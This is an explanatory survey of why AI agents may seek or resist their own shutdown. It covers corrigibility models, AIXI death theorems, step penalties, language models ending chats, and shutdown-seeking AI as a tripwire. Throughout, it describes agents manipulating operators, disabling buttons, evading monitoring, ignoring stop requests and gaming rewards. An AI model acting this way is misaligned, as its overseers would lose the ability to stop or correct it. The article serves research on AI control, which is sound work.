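# When an AI system has reason to trigger its own safeguards

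## How a shutdown button can become something an agent wants pressed

A shutdown button is the simplest safeguard engineers can give an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A safeguard here is any mechanism meant to stop, correct or detect a system that misbehaves. Other safeguards include alarms, tripwires (which halt or report a system that shows a dangerous ability) and honeypots (planted opportunities to misbehave).

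Most software simply stops when someone presses the shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero has no knowledge that people could turn it off and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends on them alone. A system's own goals start to matter when it can predict what the button does and influence whether anyone presses it. Most of the worry has been about systems that would protect themselves from the button. But by the same reasoning, a system has a reason to get the button pressed if the press, or anything the press sets off, is worth enough to the system.

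### Why staying on is useful for most goals

The usual theoretical model is an agent that maximizes expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the largest total. For example, such an agent values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5, so it would trade that chance for a certain 6. Saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand, which Thornley reads as "acts like it wants", and the arguments don't depend on a stronger meaning.

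A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and everything else it pursues is a means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a few means serve almost any final goal, and his first example is survival. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives, even if its designers placed no value on its survival as such. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose utility function counts only games of chess won against good players. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no chess and scores very low, so the robot acquires the sub-goal of staying plugged in. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it also acquires the sub-goal of stopping the roboticist. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* uses the simpler example of a machine that fetches coffee, which it cannot do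 while switched off.

Telling a machine to shut down does not guarantee that it will. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the standard theory always permits the act with the highest expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore get around the instruction if doing so has higher expected utility than obeying it.

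Philosophers dispute how far this generalizes. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and finds no better than even odds that it will make choices that promote its survival. Part of the problem is inferring that something is worth pursuing because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would be useful to nearly everyone, but few people try to get it because they would have to give up more than they are willing to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once. Money helps with many of them, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

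Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar also give a formal argument for shutdown-avoidance, which Thorstad (2026) reconstructs in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It starts with an agent in an unfamiliar situation and any reward function that makes shutting down its best move. If the reward for being off is swapped with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer the best move for a sufficiently patient agent. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that opposes it, and has many if there are many such states. If training is equally likely to instil any of the reward functions that fit the training data, most of the resulting agents will avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects this assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. The objection looks right for current language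 models, and it leaves the argument much weaker than the theorem suggests.

Both sides of this dispute accept that the agent compares the value it expects if it stays on with the value it expects if it is shut down, and tends to prefer the option with the higher value. The theory doesn't determine which option that is. Gallow's counterexample to self-preservation is an agent whose only goal is to die and who can do so immediately. Thorstad gives a more ordinary example, in which people ask a machine to stop. Their request is evidence that something terrible may happen if it continues, and an agent that takes this evidence seriously may come to prefer shutdown because of the goals it already had. A designer can also create this preference by setting a single number carelessly, as a 2015 paper showed.

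### The model of 2015

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite a rational agent's incentives to resist. They studied shutdown as a simplified case of this broader problem, and stressed that they did not expect anyone to build a literal shutdown button from their formulas.

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The problem arises because the first action can change the probability that the programmers press the button.

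The programmers start with two utility functions. One, written U<sub>N</sub>, is their first attempt at describing the task, and they do not fully trust it, which is why they want a button at all. The other, U<sub>S</sub>, rewards shutting down. The job is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
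3. It has no incentive to cause the press, whether by its own hand or through someone else.
4. Any further agents it builds, including its own successors, obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues the task as U<sub>N</sub> describes it.

Later authors usually work with a shorter list of requirements. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the press, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but it does not help with an agent that seeks the press because being shut down gives it more utility.

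The second and third requirements are also harder to test than the first. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning any run of an AI agent into a shutdown test, measures whether the agent complies after it receives a shutdown request. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U<sub>N</sub> if the button stays unpressed and U<sub>S</sub> if someone presses it. U<sub>S</sub> assigns a high constant utility if the agent shuts down after a press and a lower constant if it does not. Any such pair meets the first requirement, because shutting down is the agent's best option after a press. An agent with U<sub>S</sub> alone would behave the same whether the high constant was 1 or 1,000, but in the combined function the size matters because the agent compares the constant with the utility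 it could get from its task.

Soares and colleagues proved two theorems about the constant. Theorem 1 covers any action that makes the agent do worse at its task but makes a press less likely. The agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone if the value of shutdown is below a certain threshold. Theorem 2 covers any action that makes the agent do worse at its task but makes a press more likely. The agent prefers that action if the value of shutdown is above a certain threshold.

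Neither result is specific to buttons. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives both from gambles in a casino. In the first, a gambler has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, worth $55 on average. The house offers to cut the top prize to $90 and raise its probability to 75%. The new gamble is worth $70, so the gambler accepts a smaller top prize for a better chance of winning it. An agent that spoils its own work a little to keep the button unpressed is making the same trade. In the second gamble, a coin flip decides whether the gambler gets a red box or a blue box, each holding $100. The house offers to raise the chance of red to 75% in exchange for taking $10 out of the blue box. That would reduce the gamble's average value from $100 to $97.50, so the gambler declines. When both outcomes are worth the same, an agent has no reason to give anything up to change their odds.

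### A worked example

Suppose the agent has three first moves. If it leaves the button alone, its task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.2. If it tries to cause a press, the chance rises to 0.9, but the task is worth only 8 because the agent neglects it. If it prevents a press, the chance falls to zero, but the effort reduces the task's value to 9. The agent receives the task's value only if the button stays unpressed. If the button is pressed, the agent receives the value of shutdown instead, which is the same whichever first move it made.

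With shutdown worth 20, leaving the button alone yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, and causing a press yields 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8. The same sums for other values give this:

| Value of shutdown | Leave alone | Cause a press | Prevent a press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 9 | prevents |
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 9 | leaves the button alone |
| 20 | 12 | 18.8 | 9 | causes |

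The task and the agent's abilities are the same in all three rows, which differ only in the number the designer assigned to shutdown.

The safe values of shutdown, at which the agent leaves the button alone, lie between 5 and about 10.3. If shutdown has value *s*, preventing a press removes a 0.2 chance of getting *s* instead of 10, a gain of 0.2 × (10 − *s*). It also lowers task value by 1, a loss the agent is certain to bear because the button will stay unpressed. Prevention is therefore worthwhile when 0.2 × (10 − *s*) exceeds 1, that is, when *s* is below 5. Causing a press adds a 0.7 chance of getting *s* instead of 10, a gain of 0.7 × (*s* − 10). It also lowers task value by 2, but only in the one case in ten where the button stays unpressed, so the expected loss is 0.2. Causing a press is therefore worthwhile when *s* is above 10 + 0.2/0.7, or about 10.3.

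In general, each edge lies *uc*/*d* from the task value, where *c* is the utility lost to the manipulation, *u* is the probability that the button stays unpressed after it, and *d* is how much it changes the probability of a press. The threshold in Soares and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 is the same quantity, rearranged.

The band is lopsided. A designer who undervalues shutdown by 4 still gets an agent that leaves the button alone, while one who overvalues it by half a point gets an agent that tries to have it pressed. This asymmetry is only partly due to the particular numbers. An agent with a reliable way to cause the press loses little by neglecting its task, because the press usually comes and the shutdown value replaces whatever the task would have been worth. If the ploy were certain to work, the upper edge would be exactly 10, however much the ploy damaged the task. But an agent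 that prevents the press bears the full damage to its task. Prevention also gains little when a press was unlikely anyway, so raising the chance of an ordinary press from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the lower edge from 5 to 8.

The band narrows from both sides as manipulation takes less away from the task's value. If both losses are halved, so that the task is worth 9 after causing a press and 9.5 after preventing one, the band runs from 7.5 to about 10.14. If the original losses are cut to a tenth, it runs from 9.5 to about 10.03. With no loss, only the value 10 remains. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a roughly right value may do while the loss is large, but that it has to be closer to the exact one as the loss shrinks. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence people that take less away from its task, so a setting that was safe for one system may be unsafe for its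 successor.

Soares and colleagues think it is a poor plan to try to keep the band wide by adding penalties for deceiving the programmers or tampering with the button, which would raise *c* in the example. The penalties cover only the manipulations that the designers defined, so the agent still has an incentive to manipulate and now has reason to search for methods outside the definition. Soares and colleagues compare the plan to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

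The paper first suggests setting the value of shutdown equal to the best the agent can expect from its task if the button isn't pressed, which is 10 in the example. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice anything, however small, to change the odds of the button being pressed. But that expected value changes as the agent learns and acts, so the shutdown value has to change with it. Stuart Armstrong, the paper's fourth author, had proposed a compensating term for that purpose, but it causes failures of its own.

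### Seeking, averse and indifferent

Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse in a situation if it would reliably choose to prevent the button from being pressed, and shutdown-seeking if it would reliably choose to cause the press. An agent is indifferent if it values the two outcomes exactly equally. Indifference is fragile by definition, because the slightest improvement to either outcome produces a preference. These labels apply to an agent in a particular situation, so the same agent can be shutdown-averse while its work goes well and shutdown-seeking once the work goes badly.

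An agent can behave well without being indifferent to shutdown. When shutdown is worth 7, the agent in the example would still rather have the 10, but it leaves the button alone because it would lose more by preventing shutdown than it would gain. If it could jam the button without losing anything, it would.

Thornley's First Theorem covers that case of free manipulation. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome will try to cause it. The theorem's assumptions are weaker than expected utility maximization. They include that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. A second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes.

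The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about the consequences. Thorstad objects that an agent with any respect for human wishes would care, at least after someone had asked it to stop. The theorem therefore describes agents without that scruple, and Thornley replies that it would be difficult to instill through training.

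### The button, the off state and the aftermath

Agents may want a shutdown button pressed for different reasons, and some may value the press itself. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe how a system that engineers reward for pressing the button could come to care about the button and not about shutting down. Such a system has a reason to disable the button before pressing it, so that it keeps running.

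If its shutdown button were disconnected, an agent that wants to be off would look for a working one, or for the power cable. How long it wants to stay off also matters. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown may set up defences beforehand so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off, whereas an agent seeking permanent shutdown has less reason to do so.

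The agent in the 2015 model fits neither description. It can get its high constant only after a press, so switching itself off unprompted gains it nothing from U<sub>S</sub>. It wants the press because it can then get that constant by shutting down. An agent could also want a press for reasons unrelated to being off. If a press brought an engineer who repaired the machine and restarted it with more memory, an agent with an ordinary long-term task could want the press for the sake of the repair. An agent could likewise want to trigger a safeguard that doesn't shut it down, such as an alarm that summons help.

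## Agents that prefer to stop

In the 2015 model, designers make an agent prefer shutdown by giving shutdown too high a value. An agent can also come to prefer shutdown when nobody has given it a value. Most learning agents receive a reward at each step, a number that shapes what they learn to do. When such an agent stops running, it receives no more rewards, so its future rewards total zero. Stopping is therefore the better outcome only when the agent expects the rewards from continuing to total less than zero.

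### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter worked this out for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. No computer could run AIXI, but its generality makes it convenient for proofs. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every hypothesis a program could express and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

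The probabilities in such a hypothesis need not add up to 1. Some programs stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can sort these from the rest, so AIXI has to include them all. Suppose a hypothesis gives one percept a probability of 0.5, gives another 0.3, and rules out everything else. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. If ν is the hypothesis, *h* the history so far and *a* the action, the chance of death is

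L(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σ ν(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts *e*.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. According to Theorem 5, the two models are equivalent if that state has reward 0. Any environment with missing probability can be converted into a second one, in which the missing probability goes to a death percept that has reward 0 and repeats forever. The value of a course of action is a sum of rewards, each weighted by its probability and by a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The second environment adds only terms with reward 0 to this sum, so the total stays the same. An agent that maximizes value therefore behaves identically in both environments and treats death as worth exactly 0, even though no designer specified that value.

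Theorems 7 and 8 concern a simpler agent that already knows the true probabilities. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some alternative is worth more than 0 (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, the agent takes an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available, because death is worth 0 and everything else is worth less (Theorem 8).

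Adding the same constant to every reward normally has no effect on an agent's choices, because every option gains or loses the same amount. A designer can therefore choose a scale from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0 for convenience. But if the agent can die, the scale matters, because a dead agent stops collecting the constant. Death is then the worst possible outcome on the scale from 0 to 1 and the best on the scale from −1 to 0.

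### How subtracting a constant reverses a choice

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a small environment in which the effect is easy to compute. A safe action always earns a reward of 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent has a 50% chance of dying before it collects the reward. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the weights add up to 1.

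An agent that always plays safe gets a value of 1, which is better than always taking the risk. An agent that always takes the risk must survive one coin toss to collect its first reward, two to collect its second, and so on, which gives a value of 2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + …) = 2/3.

Now add a third action, which ends the run at once, and subtract a constant from the two rewards:

| Subtracted from each reward | Always safe | Always risky | End at once | Best choice |
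|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | safe |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | risky |
| 3 | −2 | −1/3 | 0 | end at once |

The subtraction lowers the safe policy's value most. An agent that plays safe always survives to incur the loss, so subtracting 3 lowers its value by 3. An agent that takes risks usually dies early, so its value falls by only 1.

In the middle row the rewards are 0 and 1, and the agent accepts the danger for the higher reward, though it would still rather live than die. In the bottom row both rewards are negative, and the agent prefers dying to anything it could do alive. If death were impossible, the risky action would be better by exactly 1 no matter how much the designer subtracted from the rewards, so the agent's choice would never change.

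### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't know how dangerous its environment is and has to learn from experience, which misleads it here. Martin and colleagues compare its belief in the true, risky environment with its belief in a safe version, where the probabilities of the percepts are scaled up to add to 1. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Each time it survives a real danger, it finds the safe environment more probable (Theorem 10). If every step carries a one-in-ten chance of death and the agent starts with even odds between the two environments, then after surviving 50 steps it gives the risky one a probability of about half a percent. In the long run its estimate of the chance of dying goes to zero (Theorem 11), however high the true chance is.

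For an agent that prefers to stop, this means every failed attempt is evidence that the method doesn't work, so an off-switch that often fails will gradually become less attractive. But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. In Martin and colleagues' example, an agent that has never jumped off a cliff has no reason to revise its belief that jumping is fatal. So an agent with negative rewards would presumably move on from the methods that have failed to those it hasn't tried, which may be more destructive.

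If the agent ran out of methods and concluded that nothing could kill it, the constant would no longer affect its choices. It would pursue the highest available rewards like any other agent, and a designer could no longer rely on its preference for stopping.

All of this depends on reading the missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that reading. A hypothesis may instead make no further predictions, so that the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They examine an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, which has the same value as death, so the two readings agree.

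With negative rewards, the readings give different results. On Wyeth and Hutter's reading, ending the run in the bottom row of the table would count as a reward of −2 for ever. That is no better than playing safe, so the agent would have no reason to choose it. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, so their alternative needs its own defence. Still, the result that AIXI seeks death depends a good deal on a choice of interpretation.

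### Step penalties and the ends of episodes

The question of interpretation hardly arises for the agents that engineers train, because the training software sets the value of an ending. Training usually proceeds in episodes. An episode ends when the agent succeeds or fails, and the standard calculation counts everything afterwards as zero, like the death state in Theorem 5. Engineers also often penalize each step slightly so that the agent finishes quickly. Together, these conventions can give an agent a higher total reward for failing early than for continuing.

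Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes a maze that Han and colleagues used to train a small language model. Some tiles gave a reward, others a penalty, and each step onto an ordinary tile a very small penalty. The penalty per step should be small because a large one can make it better for the agent to end the episode on a bad tile than to walk to a good one. Suppose a good tile worth 1 is 21 steps away, a bad tile worth −1 is one step away, and stepping on either ends the episode. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, walking to the good tile yields 0.79 and stepping on the bad one yields −1.01. At 0.15 per step, the totals are −2.15 and −1.15, so the agent does better to step on the bad tile, as it does at any penalty above 0.1.

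A lower penalty can have the same effect on an agent that is still learning. If the agent hasn't yet found the good tile, it may predict that it will wander for 200 steps, for a total penalty of 4 at 0.02 per step. Ending on the bad tile would bring a total penalty of only 1.02, so the agent may learn to end each episode as fast as it can and never discover the good tile. A bonus for every step creates the opposite problem by giving the agent a reason to put off finishing its task.

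Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, presented a well-known example of an agent that seemed to give up. The program plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. It uses a recording of a person's play to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, then searches for button presses that make them rise further. It played Tetris badly, and just before the pieces reached the top of the screen, it paused the game and left it paused. Losing would have reduced the numbers it was tracking, while pausing kept them unchanged.

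The other program played the Atari game Road Runner. *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2017) described agents that learned to get themselves killed near the end of the first level. Dying sent the agent back to repeat part of that level, where it could earn more points than on the second level.

Murphy's program paused the game to keep it from ending, and the Road Runner agents let their character die to get more of the highest-scoring play. Neither preferred to be off, but someone who saw only the last move could have thought so. Telling the difference requires knowing what the agent expected to happen next.

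### Language models with a way out

The same difficulty affects the evidence on language models. Several companies and research groups have given these models a way to end a conversation. It is easy to count how often the models use it, but harder to tell what they are trying to achieve when they do.

The most detailed study is *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), which calls leaving a conversation "bailing". It tested three openly available models separately with each of three ways to bail: a tool the model could call, a phrase it could output, and a temporary message asking whether it wanted to leave. The models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, replying to each user message in turn. The share of conversations in which a model left at least once ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations.

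Those figures are probably too high. The models were continuing chats that a different model had begun, which for unexplained reasons raised the rate by up to four times. The direct question also produced false positives, estimated at 22%. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues put the real-world rate at 0.06% to 7%.

They then sorted the situations in which one model had left and used them to build BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages for comparing many models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. About nine in ten of the messages are harmful requests, so these medians are a poor guide to how often models would leave in ordinary use. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid risk and used BailBench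 as one of their checks for side effects.

Models also left conversations for less obvious reasons, including user corrections, disgusting topics, and users who insisted on playing the assistant. In one case, a model made a mistake, accepted the user's correction, and left after losing confidence in its ability to give accurate information.

Leaving is also distinct from refusing. Ensign and colleagues tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions. On two models, jailbreaks tended to make the model refuse less often but leave more often. The estimated share of cases in which a model would choose to leave even though it would answer the request rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%.

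The method affected which messages prompted a model to leave, as well as how often it left. These messages differed substantially between the tool and the direct question, and moving the question into the model's standing instructions produced another pattern. Ensign and colleagues point out that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question, but the variation across methods still makes it hard to credit a model with a settled wish to leave any particular kind of conversation, let alone to be shut down.

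Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that models in public use could end some conversations. The company described the feature mainly as exploratory work on AI welfare, and said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when given the ability. Anthropic limited the feature to extreme cases. Claude may end a chat if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation. It is instructed not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Because these rules are so detailed, Claude's use of the feature is at least as much evidence of how well it follows instructions as of what it prefers.

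Newer work tries to connect exits with how good or bad a conversation is for the model. Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of past conversations, presented as the model's own, and asked which had made it happier. They used the answers to score each conversation. In a separate test, they told models they could end the conversation at any time by calling a function. Models were more likely to do so in conversations with lower scores.

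*AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's summary of the project, gives average scores on a scale where zero separates good experiences from bad. Coding scores +0.70, tedious work −0.33, talking with a user in crisis −1.34 and facing an attempted jailbreak −1.63. Talking with a user in crisis is among the worst experiences on the list, but such a user may be someone Anthropic tells Claude not to leave.

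Low scores correlate with exits, but this does not show that models begin to leave when the score falls below zero, as a comparison with the agents in Theorem 8 would require. Those agents want to stop because continuing is worth less than nothing. Williams notes that the correlation was much stronger for some models than for others. Williams also suggests that it could have another explanation, because a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate may both leave those conversations and report that they made it sad, without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues could have tested this by changing the internal state that corresponds to a low score while keeping the conversation the same, but they did not.

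### Leaving a conversation and wanting to be shut down

Even if a model clearly wanted to leave a conversation, it would not follow that it wanted to be shut down. When Claude ends a chat, only that chat closes. The user can open another immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and the model keeps running for everyone else. If the agent is the model, then ending a chat does not stop the agent.

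Goldstein and Lederman argue in *Claude's Right to Die?* (2025) that the agent is the instance, a single run of the model that lasts for one conversation. Instances of the same model don't share information, can compete with one another and can behave very differently, so they look more like separate minds than one mind doing many things at once. On this view, an instance that permanently ends its chat comes close to ending its life.

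That would make the exit a kind of shutdown, but it still wouldn't show that the instance wanted one. Goldstein and Lederman object that nobody tells the instance what is at stake. They compare the feature to a gadget that gets people out of awkward social situations but also kills them, which the manufacturer doesn't mention. Using it would show only that a person disliked the situation. When they asked an instance of Claude about the feature, it first described a reasonable safeguard, but it became unsure after they suggested that leaving might be more like suicide than a change of activity.

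The pattern of exits is also evidence against a general wish for shutdown. If shutdown were a model's only goal, as some designers have proposed for other reasons, it would have as much reason to leave a pleasant chat as an abusive one. Most models stay in the great majority of conversations. Ensign and colleagues did find a few outliers that left almost every kind of conversation at high rates. These are the likeliest candidates for having such a goal, although a model that misunderstands the tool could leave just as often.

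A preference for shutdown would be easier to detect if the model had to give something up to leave. When it can leave just by calling a tool it already has, even a very slight preference could produce an exit. Researchers could make the model give up part of its task in order to leave, or let it choose between moving to a more agreeable conversation and being shut down. Some agents continue working after a direct request to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the set of tasks, even though the agents could check that the request was genuine.

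## Making shutdown the agent's only goal

A badly chosen constant or step penalty can accidentally make an agent prefer to stop. Goldstein and Robinson propose creating this preference deliberately. They would build an AI system whose only final goal is to be shut down, and put it in a situation where it has to do useful work to achieve that goal.

Goldstein and Robinson propose "beneficial goal misalignment" as an alternative to the more common hope of giving AI systems goals that match human ones. The system has a goal that is useless to people but harmless and easy to reach, so it has little reason to gather money or computing power. People benefit because they control its access to the goal.

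### How an agent that wants to stop could be useful

The proposal combines the shutdown goal with what Goldstein and Robinson call an "unfriendly environment", meaning that something in the system's surroundings or design prevents it from shutting down until it develops an ability its designers consider dangerous.

Suppose designers who are worried about hacking give a system the goal of pressing a shutdown button, then lock the button in a safe that can be opened only by cracking cryptographic codes. They offer the system access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks, and might also let it shut down without cracking the codes once it has done enough. As long as the system can't hack, working for people is its best way to reach the button. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the button also serves as a tripwire.

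Whether the system does its task depends on how its options compare. Suppose it values shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0, and believes that finishing the task will get it shut down with probability 0.9. If it must choose between doing the task and trying to crack the safe's codes, it does the task unless it thinks its chance of cracking them is above 0.9. But if it can try the safe first and lose nothing by failing, even a 5% chance is worth taking, because the total chance of shutdown rises from 0.9 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses the resulting worry that the system will spend all its time looking for other ways to get shut down. Conitzer thinks designers can arrange things so that giving up after a short try is clearly the better choice.

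Conitzer also describes a version in which the system's primary goal is to be shut down, with a secondary goal to pursue if it fails at that. This version works even if the system doesn't trust people to keep a promise, but the system again has a goal that it can pursue only while it is on.

The bargain has another weakness, raised in replies to *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post with a similar idea. (Mr. Meeseeks is a cartoon character who finds existence painful and vanishes once his task is done.) A system that would rather never have been switched on might refuse to work on principle, since people would have no reason to build a system they expected to refuse. The author suggested making the system place some value on having been created, but that adds another goal to instil.

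### Is shutdown easier to teach than human values?

One of Goldstein and Robinson's main arguments for the proposal concerns training:

1. To train an agent to pursue a goal, designers must be able to state the goal and write a reward function that rewards achieving it.
2. Shutdown is easier to state than human flourishing, or any other goal meant to match human values.
3. Shutdown is a safe goal, because a system that is off does nothing.
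4. Designers can reward shutdown by putting a shutdown button in the training environment and giving the agent a large reward whenever it presses the button.
5. Designers therefore have a better chance of producing an agent with this safe goal than one whose goals match human values.

Goldstein and Robinson add that the same goal would suit any application. A goal that is safe for an agent that makes paperclips may not help someone designing an agent to run a business, but both agents could have the goal of shutting down.

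The second premise is plausible for shutdown alone. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold, which is far easier to measure than human flourishing. But the measurement covers only monitored machines, so a capable system might meet the definition by moving its work to other machines. It might also shut down in a way that does enormous damage, as in Conitzer's example of a system that blows up the world. Designers want a system to shut down quickly, by an approved method and with few side effects, which is much harder to define.

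One reply to *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* argued that if designers could give a system the goal of shutting down without harming anyone or building other agents, they could presumably give it the goal of doing a useful task under the same restrictions. They then wouldn't need the shutdown goal. The author answered that shutdown is an unusually easy case, but was unsure whether that intuition was justified. The intuition has some merit, because a system that shuts down at once has little time to cause side effects, but this advantage disappears if the system has a reason to delay.

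The fourth premise is weaker, because agents often learn something other than what their designers meant to reward. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that was rewarded for raising the bottom of a Lego block, so that it would learn to stack the block on another one. It learned to flip the block over instead. Similarly, an agent trained with a shutdown button may come to care about the button being pressed instead of about being shut down. Rewards in training can't separate the two goals, because every press also shuts the agent down.

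As a remedy, Goldstein and Robinson suggest making all the rewards negative, so that the agent prefers to stop. This removes the agent's attachment to a button, but also its reason to use the button instead of ending the run another way. Martin and colleagues, whose theorems the suggestion relies on, warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

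Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". This wording rules out both a press that leaves the system running and a shutdown by other means. To teach this goal by reward, designers would also have to include disconnected buttons and other off-switches in training and give no reward for using them.

Repeated training could also produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. Such an agent would want people to restart it, or would arrange the restarts itself. Watching it press the button wouldn't reveal this goal. Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), which also argues for making shutdown the agent's goal, recommends testing for that goal by giving the system a chance to kill itself. But an agent that valued the button itself, or wanted many shutdowns, would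 also pass this test.

Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft of their paper on the forum LessWrong in 2023, where the pseudonymous writer Gwern questioned whether the training would generalize. A system trained on many tasks could learn that the button brings a reward in one environment, recognize when it was in a different one, and ignore shutdown there. Goldstein replied that some agents built around language models don't need to learn the goal from rewards, because a designer can state it in English. But instructions are only one influence on what a language model does. Conitzer points out that a model trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had also achieved its secondary goal.

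### Staying on to collect the reward

If an agent is rewarded only for pressing the shutdown button and seldom finds it, the agent gets few rewards to learn from. Engineers often deal with this by also rewarding progress toward the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding progress can go badly wrong.

Their example has three states. The agent earns 0 per step in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward, *M*, in the goal state. Each time it tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with a small probability, ε. From the intermediate state it can move to the goal or stay put, and from the goal it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

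ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

per step. If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, that comes to about 0.97.

Now suppose the designers change the reward for the intermediate state from −1 to 5 because that state is on the way to the goal. An agent that keeps moving collects an average of only 1.03 per step, since it spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. Staying in the intermediate state yields 5 per step, so the agent stays there. Under the original rewards, it is losing 1 per step, the worst possible result. Any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state, only about 1% of the reward for the goal, would have had the same effect.

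Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this within the three-state example. It covers designers who mix each state's true reward with its value, which measures the future reward the state leads to. However small the share of value, an agent that maximizes the mixed reward ends up with the worst result if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

The theorem doesn't cover shutdown, which Marklund and colleagues discuss only informally. If people want an agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful as a means to that end. If the agent also earns a reward for those steps, it may stay on to keep collecting it.

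Suppose pressing the button earns 100 and ends the run, while standing next to it earns 1 per step. If the agent values a reward one step away at 99.5% of an immediate one, waiting a step earns 1 and reduces the value of the press by only 0.5, so the agent waits. The same comparison holds at every later step, so it never presses the button. At 98%, waiting would reduce the value of the press by 2, and the agent would press at once. The agent therefore fails to shut down because it is patient, and a system needs patience to make long-term plans.

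Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Ibarz and others trained an agent on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, after which the game ended and it could earn no more reward. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

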